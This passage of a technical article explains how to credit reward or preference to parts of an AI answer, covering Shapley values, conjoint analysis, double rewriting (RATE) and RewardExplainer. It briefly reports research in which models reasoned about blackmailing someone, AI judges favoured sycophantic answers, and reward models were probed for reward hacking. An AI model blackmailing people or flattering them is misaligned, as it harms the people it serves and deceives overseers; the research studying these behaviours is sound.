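However, the group scores are hard to interpret because only the totals and the differences between them have a fixed meaning. Suppose u₁ gives A's explanation 10 points when paired with A's code and 5 points when paired with B's. We can subtract 5 from u₁ and add 5 to u₂ whenever A's code is present, and do the opposite whenever B's code is present. Every output keeps its total, but u₁ now gives A's explanation 5 points with A's code and 10 with B's. Braziunas and Boutilier say that utility can "flow" between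 groups through the components they share.

### Averaging over the order of the swaps

The two routes from B to A gave conflicting credits because each part's effect depended on whether the other was already in place. The Shapley value resolves the conflict by averaging over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the change in reward when the components in the set S come from A and the others from B. With n components, the credit of component i is

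φ_i = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders and S is the set of components swapped in before i. In the example, the explanation gets (−2 + 2)/2 = 0 and the code gets (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

The two credits add up to A's true lead of 1. Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that divides the whole total, treats interchangeable components equally, gives nothing to a component that never changes the result, and gives each component the sum of its separate credits when two such problems are added together. These properties make it attractive for dividing a reward during training.

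The average credit can mislead someone editing an answer. The explanation's average is 0, the same as if raters never read explanations, but putting the other answer's explanation into either A or B lowers that answer's score by 2 points.

Mohammadi, in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, deals with this ambiguity by reporting, beside each Shapley value, the component's effect when it changes first and its effect when it changes last. These are −2 and +2 for the explanation, and −1 and +3 for the code. In both pairs the second number is 4 higher than the first, and this difference is the interaction. With more than two components, a gap between the numbers shows that some interaction exists, but not which components cause it.

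Mohammadi tested language models in place of survey respondents, with no human raters. The models chose between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Mohammadi applied ten small changes to the question's wording and layout in every combination, producing 1,024 versions. For one model, Muse Glimmer, joining the two lines that describe the flights raised the log-odds of choosing the cheaper flight by 0.38 when it was the only change, but lowered them by 0.38 when the other nine changes were already in place. The Shapley value of this change was −0.08.

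Another test added the word "only" before the lower price. With the original wording, this raised the same model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%. Across all 1,024 versions, adding the word raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. A researcher who tested a single version could have reported any of the three results. People may well be less sensitive to such details than language models, but many developers now use language models to judge outputs, and this instability could directly affect those judgements.

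Credit also depends on how the text is divided into components. Mohammadi calculated the share of total credit, ignoring signs, that went to the prices and travel times in a question. For the model Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share was 19% when almost every word was a separate component, 41% with ten longer spans, and 65% when all the words other than these four values counted as one component. Credits are comparable only between analyses that use the same division, starting point and scale.

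### One swap at a time or every combination

Mixing components from two sources with k components each gives 2^k possible outputs, so a researcher has to decide how many to show. The smallest plan is to rate a baseline and, for each component, one version with only that component swapped. A full factorial design covers every combination.

The factorial design can be more precise for the same number of ratings. Suppose there are three components and enough money for eight ratings, each with independent noise of variance s². The factorial design rates each of the eight outputs once. To estimate the effect of the explanation, the researcher subtracts the average rating of the four outputs with B's explanation from the average rating of the four with A's. Each average has variance s²/4, so the difference has variance s²/2.

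The alternative is to rate the baseline and the three single swaps twice each. Each average then has variance s²/2, and the difference between two of them has variance s². Matching the factorial design's precision would take 16 ratings. In the factorial design, every rating helps estimate every component's effect, whereas with single swaps a rating of the new explanation does not help estimate the effect of the code. For k components and the same total number of ratings, the variance with single swaps is (k + 1)/2 times as large, or 4 times as large with seven components.

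The single-swap plan also cannot estimate interactions. The factorial design can, though less precisely than it estimates main effects. The interaction between the explanation and the code combines four averages of two ratings each, so its variance is 4 × s²/2 = 2s², four times that of a main effect. Measuring an interaction as large as a main effect with the same relative precision therefore takes four times as many ratings, and measuring an interaction half as large takes 16 times as many. A study just big enough to detect main effects will miss most interactions of moderate size.

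This calculation assumes equal noise in both designs. *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) notes that people find it easy to compare two computers that differ only in brand, but much harder when the processor, memory, screen and price also differ. Raters may therefore judge more consistently when they see a baseline and a single swap side by side. With three components, halving the noise variance this way would cancel the factorial design's advantage in precision, but single swaps still wouldn't measure the interactions.

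When effects interact, the two designs also measure different effects. In a single swap starting from A, replacing A's explanation with B's lowers the score by 2 points. A factorial design averages this loss with the 2-point gain from making the same replacement beside B's code, giving a main effect of zero. The single swap is more useful for deciding whether to change A, while the factorial average is more useful if the same explanation will appear beside many kinds of code.

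Researchers can save money by rating only half of the combinations. With three components, the usual half contains four of the eight outputs, chosen so that each version of each component appears twice. The estimate for the explanation's effect then includes the interaction between the code and the usage example, and no analysis of those four outputs can separate the two. This is harmless if the interactions are small, but a researcher who has never tested them doesn't know whether they are.

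### What conjoint surveys estimate

Market researchers have run this kind of experiment on people for decades, calling it conjoint analysis. A typical survey shows two product descriptions with randomly chosen prices, colours and other features, and asks which one the respondent would buy. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2013) introduced the method to many political scientists, who now use it to study choices between candidates, immigrants and policies. The aim is to find out which components of a complex option influence people, and the same question arises with AI outputs.

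They proposed the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which is the change in the probability that people choose an option when one component changes, averaged over the other components, the opposing option and the respondents. In the example, suppose the option and the opposing option are each equally likely to be any of the four combinations. Outputs with A's code win 58.5% of comparisons and outputs with B's code win 41.5%, so the AMCE of A's code is 17 percentage points. The AMCE of A's explanation is zero.

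The AMCE depends on both how many raters prefer each version of a component and how strongly they prefer it. If 60% of raters slightly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones, the AMCE can favour long answers. It also differs from a head-to-head win rate, because each version of the component is compared with the same range of outputs.

A component's average effect depends on how often each combination appears in the survey. On the reward scale, A's explanation has an effect of +2 beside A's code and −2 beside B's. If 90% of the outputs contain A's code, the average effect is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = +1.6. If only 10% do, it is −1.6, even though the raters are unchanged.

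de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the conjoint studies they reviewed in political science gave every version of every component the same probability. They reanalysed one in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of imaginary candidates. The original estimate for congressional candidates was that being a woman changed support by −0.09 percentage points, which is practically nothing. The profiles, however, included many combinations of party, policies and background that are rare among real politicians. Weighted to resemble the actual members of Congress, the data showed a disadvantage for women running as Republicans and an advantage for women running as Democrats.

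Equal weights would be just as unrealistic for spliced answers, because half of the outputs in the example would contain a contradiction that the model never wrote. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend choosing weights that match the population of interest, either when creating the profiles or afterwards, using a model with pairwise interactions between components. For training, a natural choice is the policy's own output distribution.

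That choice causes problems when two components almost always occur together. *Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes the natural effect of a property of a text, which includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies it, from its isolated effect. The natural effect of optimism, for instance, includes the effect of the positive emotion that usually comes with it. *Text-Transport* estimates natural effects, partly because it is unclear what optimism without positive emotion would mean. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) instead estimates isolated effects, by averaging the effect of the chosen property over all possible variations of the rest of the text. Doing this with existing texts requires a good description of the rest, and omitting anything important from that description can bias the estimate.

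All of these quantities come from the same four rewards:

| Quantity | A's explanation | A's code |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding it to B | −2 | −1 |
| Loss from replacing it in A | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley value, or average with equal weights | 0 | 1 |
| Average when 90% of the other parts come from A | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Natural effect when only matching pairs occur | 1 | 1 |

The last row assigns the whole difference between A and B to each part. A holistic label has the same ambiguity, and removing it requires outputs in which the parts occur separately.

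### Measuring the interaction itself

The conventional interaction of 4 could reflect a special synergy between A's parts, but since B's parts match too, it could equally reflect a mismatch in the two hybrids. The conventional formula attributes the interaction to A because it treats B as the baseline, and any combination that contains a baseline part, including each hybrid, automatically gets an interaction of zero. With explanations and code from many sources, a different baseline can change which combinations appear to interact most.

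*Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* (Egami and Imai, 2019) proposed a measure without this problem, the average marginal interaction effect. It is the total effect of changing from one combination to another, minus the average effect of each component. Changing from B with A's explanation to A raises the reward from 0 to 3. Only the code changes, and its average effect is 1, so the interaction effect is the remaining 2 points. Changing from B to A has a total effect of 1, and the average effects are 0 for the explanation and 1 for the code, so the interaction effect is 0.

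With equal weights, this gives both matching answers an interaction bonus of 1 and both hybrids a penalty of 1. The sizes of these four terms add up to the conventional 4. The differences between combinations don't depend on which one is the baseline, so a researcher can rank the interactions. The interactions still depend on the weights, because the average effects do.

Egami and Imai applied the measure to a survey in Uganda, in which 547 people chose between imaginary presidential candidates. Earlier research had found that many voters favour candidates of their own ethnic group. The survey's original analysis found that voters tended to do so only when the candidate had a good record in office, a condition that an average over all records would have hidden.

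Interactions aren't always so important. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which people chose between proposals for regulating AI that differed in three components. It found no significant interaction among all three, and one between safety goals and government authority that was small compared with the main effects. The study concluded that adding up the separate effects was a reasonable approximation. This is a favourable case, because designers of such surveys choose components that can be combined freely. The sentences of an explanation refer to each other and to the code, so there is less reason to expect their effects to add up.

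For judges that are themselves language models, the question is largely open. *JudgeProfile* (2026) summarizes each judge's priorities with a single set of weights for different qualities, but warns that this does not show that the judge simply adds the weighted qualities together. Judges may weigh qualities differently for different requests or respond to combinations of them. For three of the four judges studied, training on the full data worked better than adjusting the weights, and *JudgeProfile* suggests interactions between qualities as a possible reason.

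### The case for judging the whole

This suggests an argument for keeping holistic labels as they are. Users receive complete answers, and much of an answer's quality depends on how its parts fit together. An explanation is useful because it explains the code it accompanies, and a warning is useful because nothing else in the answer mentions the problem. On this view, dividing the reward between the explanation and the code is a mistake. A rater who judges the whole answer takes the fit into account without anyone having to define it.

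One reply is that fit is measurable, because the interaction between the explanation and the code can be estimated if raters see enough combinations. De la Cuesta and colleagues argue that conjoint analysis is worthwhile because components influence people jointly. If components didn't interact, researchers could ask about each one separately instead of building complete profiles.

The argument from fit is also much stronger against some methods than others. If a developer asks raters to score each part on its own and then adds up the scores, the data don't record how well the parts fit together. In a one-component comparison, the rater still judges two whole outputs, so any mismatch can affect the choice. The mistake is to assume afterwards that the result applies to every other output.

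Still, there can be a great many combinations to test. Ten components have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each pair or group could have its own interaction. Smooth flow between paragraphs may depend on nearly all the components at once. In practice, a researcher has to guess which interactions matter and test those, and only the holistic label covers the rest.

Some interactions are more useful to know than others. The interaction of 4 in the example comes from contradictions that splicing created. A developer could avoid it by always moving the explanation and the code together, and a policy that already writes matching parts would lose nothing. An interaction between tone and accuracy is different, because ordinary outputs include both confident correct answers and confident wrong ones. A confident tone might make a correct answer more useful and a wrong answer more harmful. If most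 of the answers in a survey are correct, the average effect of confidence will be positive, and a policy that learns only the average will also write its wrong answers more confidently.

### Predicting by addition, then testing together

Someone who only wants the best combination may not need to estimate the interactions. Egami and Imai note that averaged quantities such as theirs may be of little use for this purpose, and that researchers usually estimate the effects of specific combinations instead. The problem is deciding which combinations to try.

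Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Research*, study agent harnesses, the software around a language model that manages its tools, memory and sequence of work. They measure success on tasks rather than people's preferences, but the problem has the same form. They divide a harness into five modules, write alternative versions of each, and first test every new version alone in the original harness. They then add up the separate gains to predict the gain of each possible combination, build the most promising combinations, and base the final choice on tests of these complete systems.

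The results show why the second step is necessary. On 57 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps, the original harness with the model Qwen3.5-27B completed 67.8%. Changing one module at a time gave:

| Harness | Tasks completed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| New tool interface | 72.5% | 4.7 |
| New context management | 74.9% | 7.1 |
| New skills | 73.7% | 5.9 |
| New memory | 81.3% | 13.5 |
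| New workflow | 77.2% | 9.4 |
| All five together | 84.8% | 17.0 |

The separate gains add up to 40.6 points, which would mean completing 108% of the tasks. Part of the gap between this and the actual figure comes from the 100% ceiling, since two modules can't both turn the same failure into a success. Adding the gains in log-odds keeps the total below 100% but still predicts 94%, well above the actual figure. Noise in the separate scores may explain part of the remaining gap, since three of the five had standard deviations of more than 5 points across three runs.

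With GPT-5.4-mini, the best combination used three new modules. Adding their separate effects predicted 81.8%, but testing them together gave 77.2%. In both cases the combination was better than any single module, so the shortlist was useful even though its predictions were too high.

Yang and colleagues also found that the module that scored best alone wasn't the best in combination. Replacing a skills module that scored 75.4% alone with one that scored 73.7% raised the complete system from 80.7% to 84.8%. The two standalone scores differ by only about one task out of 57, which doesn't establish that the first module was better by itself. Still, the result shows that a small lead in a single-swap test is little help in predicting how well a component will work alongside different components. With human raters, a similar plan would use a few judgements of each swap to choose promising hybrids,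 then use most of the judgements to compare those hybrids with the original answers.

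## Edits that change more than intended

The calculations so far assume that two outputs differ in only one component, but edits often change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to make an answer about aluminium foil longer and change nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed a typo in the answer, "keep them form heating". A reward model's score for the answer rose from 0.079 to 0.095 after this edit, then to 0.104 when GPT-4o made the new version shorter again. At least part of the first increase therefore probably came from tidier writing rather than the added length.

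### Off-target changes and unnatural outputs

An off-target change is one that an edit makes to something the editor meant to leave alone. Language models make many of them because they tend to improve whatever they rewrite. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) traces this to their training, which favours fluent text even when the instruction is to correct only clear errors. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found a similar tendency in code. It examined 530 successful repairs in which five leading models had changed far more than necessary, for example by adding defensive checks or changing what a function returns. If an editor renames the variable `seen` in answer A and also adds a check for unhashable items, raters may prefer the new version because of the check.

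An edit can also produce an unnatural output, one that no policy would plausibly write. A check for off-target changes can miss this problem. For example, pasting B's explanation above A's code leaves every other character unchanged, but the explanation contradicts the code. A check for unnatural outputs can also miss an off-target change, such as a corrected typo, because the answer still reads naturally.

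The two problems also bias credit differently. An off-target change adds its own value to the component's, so a new explanation that comes with typo fixes gets credit for the fixes. A visible seam lowers the hybrid's score in either direction of the swap. Suppose A's explanation is better than B's by 0.5 and a seam lowers the reward by 0.8. Replacing A's explanation with B's then lowers A's reward by 1.3, which makes A's explanation look very valuable. Putting A's explanation into B changes B's reward by 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which makes the same explanation look harmful. The average of 1.3 and −0.3 is the correct 0.5, but the gap between them appears as an interaction effect of 1.6, all of which comes from the seams.

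Unnatural text can also hide an effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the written reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other runs changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely in some cases. About a quarter of the handwritten and copied sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding reasoning, compared with 11% of the sentences generated on the spot.

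Macar and colleagues found that sentences copied from the same model's other runs did no better than handwritten ones, which is discouraging for splicing. However, they measured how a model continues its own reasoning, where it can ignore a misplaced sentence and write something else. A rater reads a finished answer with the misplaced sentence still in it, and may mark the answer down for it.

### Rewriting twice

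*RATE* is a method for removing the effect of off-target changes when a researcher uses a language model to rewrite an attribute. Let W be 1 if an output has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be two versions of the same output that differ only in W, and let R be the reward. The average treatment effect is

ATE = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

where E is the average over all outputs. The same average over only the outputs that already have the attribute is the effect on the treated, or ATT. Over the outputs that lack it, it is the effect on the untreated, or ATU. These can differ. If a policy usually includes warnings where they are needed, removing a warning from an answer that has one will do more harm than adding one to another answer does good.

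The naive estimate is the average reward of outputs with the attribute minus the average reward of outputs without it, so it includes the effects of every other difference between the two groups. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, found substantial bias in such estimates and proposed adjusting statistically for the text's other content. Reber and colleagues instead compare versions of the same output.

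The single-rewrite estimate compares each original with a rewrite that adds or removes the attribute. Suppose the true effect is 0.5, every original contains typos, and every rewrite fixes them, which is worth 0.3. If we set the reward of an output with typos and without the attribute to 0, the results are:

| Original output | Original's reward | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
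|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Lacks the attribute | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The typo fixes make the attribute look less valuable when the rewrite removes it and more valuable when the rewrite adds it. If half of the outputs have the attribute, the two errors cancel and the average is 0.5. If 80% have it, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. In general, if a share p has the attribute, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.3(1 − 2p). Collecting more outputs with the same share doesn't remove this error.

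*RATE* rewrites the first rewrite to restore the attribute's original value, then compares the two rewrites. Both have their typos fixed, so the difference is 0.5 in each row. *RATE* uses the original only as the text to rewrite and to determine whether the example counts towards the ATT or the ATU.

Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. They divide an output's features other than W into Z, which rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and ξ, which it may change (such as spelling).

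- **Errors don't depend on direction.** After a rewrite, ξ follows the same distribution whether the rewrite added or removed the attribute.
- **Errors add to the reward.** The reward has the form R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ), so the value of the altered features doesn't depend on the attribute or the topic.

Under the first assumption, both rewrites have the same expected value of R₂(ξ), so this term cancels when we subtract one rewrite's reward from the other's. This leaves R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z), which by the second assumption is also the true effect in the original text. By the theorem, if the reward has a finite range and the outputs are independent samples that include some with the attribute and some without, the double-rewrite estimates of the ATE, ATT and ATU are unbiased, with errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The attribute may still interact with the topic, because R₁ covers both. Reber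 and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer but not that they always do.

### When the errors do not cancel

The first assumption fails if adding an attribute also adds something else that removing the attribute takes away. Suppose a friendlier rewrite also adds a useful example worth 0.1, and a more neutral rewrite deletes that example. The double-rewrite estimate of friendliness is then 0.6 instead of 0.5. More generally, the bias is the average value of the off-target changes when adding the attribute minus their average value when removing it. Length is an obvious risk because longer versions of a text tend to contain more information.

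The second assumption fails when the attribute's effect depends on whether the text has typos. Suppose the attribute is a formal tone, which adds 0.5 to the reward of a text with typos but 0.7 to that of a clean one, where it looks less out of place. Fixing the typos in an informal text still adds 0.3. If an informal text with typos has a reward of 0, the clean informal text gets 0.3 and the clean formal text gets 1.0. Double rewriting compares only these clean versions and gives 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, although the true effect in the original texts, which have typos, is 0.5.

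Single rewriting gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for formal originals and 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 for informal ones, so its average in balanced data is 0.6. This happens to be closer to the truth than the double-rewrite estimate of 0.7. But 0.7 is the correct effect of a formal tone in clean text, so it may be more useful to a developer whose policy rarely makes typos.

### Tests with known answers

To test the method on an attribute with a known effect, Reber and colleagues chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to its quality. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. In one example, the original review had typos in 30% of its words and received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the reward at −5.6. The single-rewrite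 estimate for this review is therefore −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.

Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Balancing the data would not have corrected the single-rewrite estimate here, because only one of the two groups had typos to fix.

In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, using about 9,000 film reviews. They increased the share of long reviews among the positive ones from 50% to 100% and reduced it among the negative ones to match. The naive estimate changed greatly, but the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly downwards. The second rewrite therefore matters most when the first makes large unintended changes.

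Results for several leading reward models also depended heavily on the method. Naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than double-rewrite estimates, and Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. One of the models, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to correct biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including its preference for length. Double rewriting suggests it improved less than the naive comparison implied, and that it may have started to penalize complexity.

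Some attributes can't be rewritten sensibly. For example, a neutral question about folding clothes has no clear sentiment, and after two rewrites GPT-4o had turned it into a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". Double rewriting can't fix this, because the two versions being compared no longer differ in any well-defined attribute of the original. Reber and colleagues checked samples by eye and avoided datasets with this problem.

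### Showing the rewrites to people

These experiments measured reward models, but people can also compare two rewrites. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make pairs that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each attribute, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority choice with the choices of reward models and language models acting as judges.

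The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time on list formatting, but more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The language-model judges chose the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it about half the time. The rewriting procedure can therefore be used with human raters, but an effect measured on a reward model may have the opposite sign for people.

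Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that models preferred the more verbose version in 60.1% of cases, so some preference for length remains after double rewriting. Their rewrites deliberately added padding, which is a narrower change than lengthening an answer in whatever way seems natural.

A reward model scores each text separately, whereas a human rater usually sees both versions side by side and may notice small differences they would otherwise miss. A typo can also affect a reward model's score much more than a rater's judgment, or the reverse. The assumption that errors contribute additively to the reward would need separate testing with human raters, on the Bradley-Terry scale.

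### Adding a behaviour and taking it away

*RATE* starts with an attribute that a researcher has chosen, whereas in *RewardExplainer* a language model proposes the causes to test, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". An editor then adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposed cause passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

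The evaluation used 300 new pairs, with three proposed causes for each. The explainers were GPT-4o and smaller models trained to propose causes that pass both tests. The table gives the pass rates for three reward models. For each reward model, it shows the trained explainer whose causes passed both tests most often.

| Reward model | Explainer | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both |
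|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| FsfairX | Best trained | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | GPT-4o | 49.8% | 44.3% | 35.0% |
| Skywork | Best trained | 59.4% | 51.7% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | GPT-4o | 48.8% | 46.9% | 38.1% |
| RM-Mistral | Best trained | 61.0% | 56.1% | 45.3% |

These rates are surprisingly low for a test that requires only the right sign. If edits moved the score up or down at random, about half would pass each test, and GPT-4o's causes did slightly worse than that. The procedure discards a cause if the behaviour doesn't distinguish the two answers, and the editor can decline to make an edit. The rates are probably low because they count these cases as failures. The percentages match whole numbers out of roughly 900 proposals, which supports this explanation.

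### Wrong explanations or poor edits

A failed test can mean that the proposed cause was wrong or that the edit was bad. The pattern of failures gives some evidence of which. If GPT-4o's results on the two FsfairX tests were independent, only 0.456 × 0.435, or about 20%, of the causes it proposed would pass both. In fact, 36% do, so a cause that passes or fails one test tends to do the same on the other. Random editing errors wouldn't produce this pattern, but wrong causes would, and so would behaviours that are hard to edit in either direction.

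Systematic editing errors can also make real causes fail the tests. Suppose every edit tidies the text, which adds 0.3 to the score. Adding or removing a behaviour with no effect then raises the score by 0.3, so the behaviour passes the addition test and correctly fails the removal test. But a behaviour with a true effect of 0.2 changes the score by +0.5 when added and by −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1 when removed, so it also fails the removal test. A cause can pass both tests only if its effect is larger than the editing error. Requiring both tests protects well against false causes but misses real ones with small effects.

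*RewardExplainer* also had two AI judges rate the edits on 50 pairs, from 1 to 10, for making the intended change and preserving the rest. Edits that focused on specific phrases averaged between 9.2 and 9.6. When the editor received only a general instruction, removals averaged 8.0 to 8.4 and additions about 9.4. This suggests that obviously bad edits weren't the main reason for the failures. However, one of the judges was the model that wrote the edits, and a high rating for preservation doesn't rule out a small change that the reward model is sensitive to.

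In one published example, the proposed cause was that the better answer invited the user to say which type of wave they meant. The editor added this invitation to the worse answer by replacing an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, which also removed a distraction. The score rose by 2.47. Deleting the invitation from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.31. The cause passed both tests, but the 2.47 rise is a poor measure of the invitation's value.

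A separate test suggests that the explainer learned more than how to propose behaviours that are easy to edit, which was a risk of training it on causes that passed. An AI judge saw only a proposed cause and the two answers, and predicted which answer the reward model had preferred. On FsfairX, the judge was right 92% of the time with the best trained explainer's causes and 75% with GPT-4o's.

A reward model gives the same score every time, so a tiny increase counts as a pass. With human raters, the same procedure would be far more expensive because each edit worth 0.3 would need about 180 judgements.

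### Using the discovered causes to correct reward models

*RewardExplainer* then looked for causes that passed both tests in pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human preference. For RM-Mistral, these included padding, polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. GPT-4o inserted such behaviours into answers that people had rejected, and the reward models were then trained on the resulting pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. Control models were trained on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary.

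On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, FsfairX improved from 70.2% to 74.8% with ordinary pairs and to 77.8% with the targeted mix. RM-Mistral improved from 70.2% to 76.2% and 78.7%, respectively, and Skywork from 76.9% to 77.6% and 78.0%. Ordinary pairs alone therefore produced more than half of each model's improvement. The targeted pairs made a larger difference on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where FsfairX improved from 62.6% to 65.1% with ordinary pairs and to 70.4% with the mix. Accuracy on a general test, JudgeBench, changed by less than two points for all three models.

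These training pairs have the same weakness as single rewrites. GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answers, so a reward model could learn to penalize other traces of GPT-4o's editing. Rewriting both answers would remove that clue.

### Checking the edits

The simplest check is to measure how much text changed. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, and a large distance for a small intended change suggests that the edit went too far. In code repair, *When Models Edit Too Much* found that telling models to preserve the original code reduced unnecessary changes. A small distance is less informative, since changing 200 grams of butter to 800 ruins a recipe but replaces only one character.

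Reversing an edit gives a better idea of what else it changed. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked models to transform documents and then undo the transformation, for example by splitting a ledger into categories and merging it again. The best of 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% for restoring the document after one round trip and 80.9% after ten. These tasks are harder than changing the tone of an answer, but they show that errors accumulate. General similarity measures, including a language model's judgement, explained at most a quarter of the variation in scores from checks written for each type of document.

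The second rewrite in *RATE* is also a reverse edit. In the worked example, an original without the attribute has a reward of 0 and its second rewrite has a reward of 0.3, a difference exactly equal to the value of the typo fixes. But a second rewrite that matches the original doesn't prove that the first edit was good, because an editor that changes nothing in either direction also produces a perfect match.

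A researcher can check for seams by mixing edited and untouched outputs and asking people who don't know which is which to find the edited ones. Results from a related task suggest using practised raters. In *RoFT* (2020), people read passages that began as human writing and continued as machine writing. They located the exact boundary 15.8% of the time, and their guesses were on average two sentences too late. *Real or Fake Text?* (2022) found that people can improve at this with practice. Raters may also dislike a seam without knowing where it is, so it helps to ask whether anything in the output seems inconsistent.

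An automatic check can remove the worst cases first. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, measured how predictable each altered answer was to a small language model, and asked larger models whether answers meant to stay good were still good. The predictability check can catch garbled text, but a fluent explanation of the wrong code would pass it.

Control edits measure the effect of editing itself. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a language model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. A simple paraphrase changed the answer in 14.1%, so the first figure is not evidence of gender bias on its own. In their reanalysis of an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

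A control edit should change about as much text as the edit under study. In the same experiments, increasing the share of paraphrased words from 5% to 60% raised the rate of changed answers from 6% to 14% on one question. An edit that should have a large effect is also worth including, to confirm that the test can detect one. When Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped a patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller of their two models changed its answer 87% of the time.

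Tests of reward models need such controls too. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the request and both answers, which should leave the ranking unchanged. The accuracy of a reward model with standard training fell by 5.0 points on ordinary conversations and 11.8 points on safety questions.

Edits can be imperfect if their errors are small compared with the effect. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to find irrelevant features that sway AI judges, proves that the error in the features it identifies is at most twice the ratio of the editing error to the strength of the intended signal.

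With human raters, a researcher can estimate the editing error and subtract it. In the worked example, a rewrite that adds the attribute leads the original by 0.8 and wins 69% of comparisons. A control rewrite that only fixes typos leads by 0.3 and wins 57%. The difference, 0.5, is the true effect. This method takes two sets of judgements, whose random errors add up, whereas comparing a double-rewritten pair takes only one. The control is still useful when the second rewrite is unreliable, and it shows how much of the uncorrected result came from the editing.

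## Judging one aspect at a time, and how reliable the labels are

A researcher can avoid editing errors by leaving both answers unchanged and collecting a separate label for each aspect. One pair can supply a label for every aspect the researcher thinks to ask about, but the rater still has to ignore most of the answers' content when judging each aspect.

### Ratings, checklists and marked spans

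The most familiar per-aspect label is a rating on a named attribute. *SummEval* (2020) had raters read a news article and score each of several summaries of it from 1 to 5 on four attributes: relevance (covering the important content), consistency (sticking to the facts in the article), fluency (the quality of the individual sentences), and coherence (the quality of the summary as a whole).

A checklist replaces the scale with yes/no questions. For answer A, these might include "Does the function keep the items in order?" and "Does the explanation say that the items must be hashable?" HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with AI, has a separate checklist of up to 32 items for each conversation. Such questions leave little room for interpretation, but someone has to write new ones for every request.

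Raters can also mark a span of text and say what is wrong with it. In A, a rater might highlight "This works for any list" and label it a false claim. Professional translation evaluators similarly mark each error and record its type and severity. Unlike a rating, a marked span shows where the problem is, but people often disagree about where a problem begins and ends. In one comparison of span edits, raters agreed moderately on which output was better, with a kappa of 0.47, and hardly at all on the exact spans. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement.

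All of these labels depend on how well the question defines the aspect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn that when a criterion is vague, an AI annotator tends to judge a surface feature instead, such as fluency or promotional language. The traditional remedy for human raters is to attach a concrete example to each point on the scale.

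### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers who rated a man highly for intelligence also tended to rate him highly for physique, leadership and character. The ratings were more closely related than the qualities themselves could plausibly be. Thorndike concluded that the officers' general impression of a man had influenced how they rated each quality. Psychologists now call this the halo effect.

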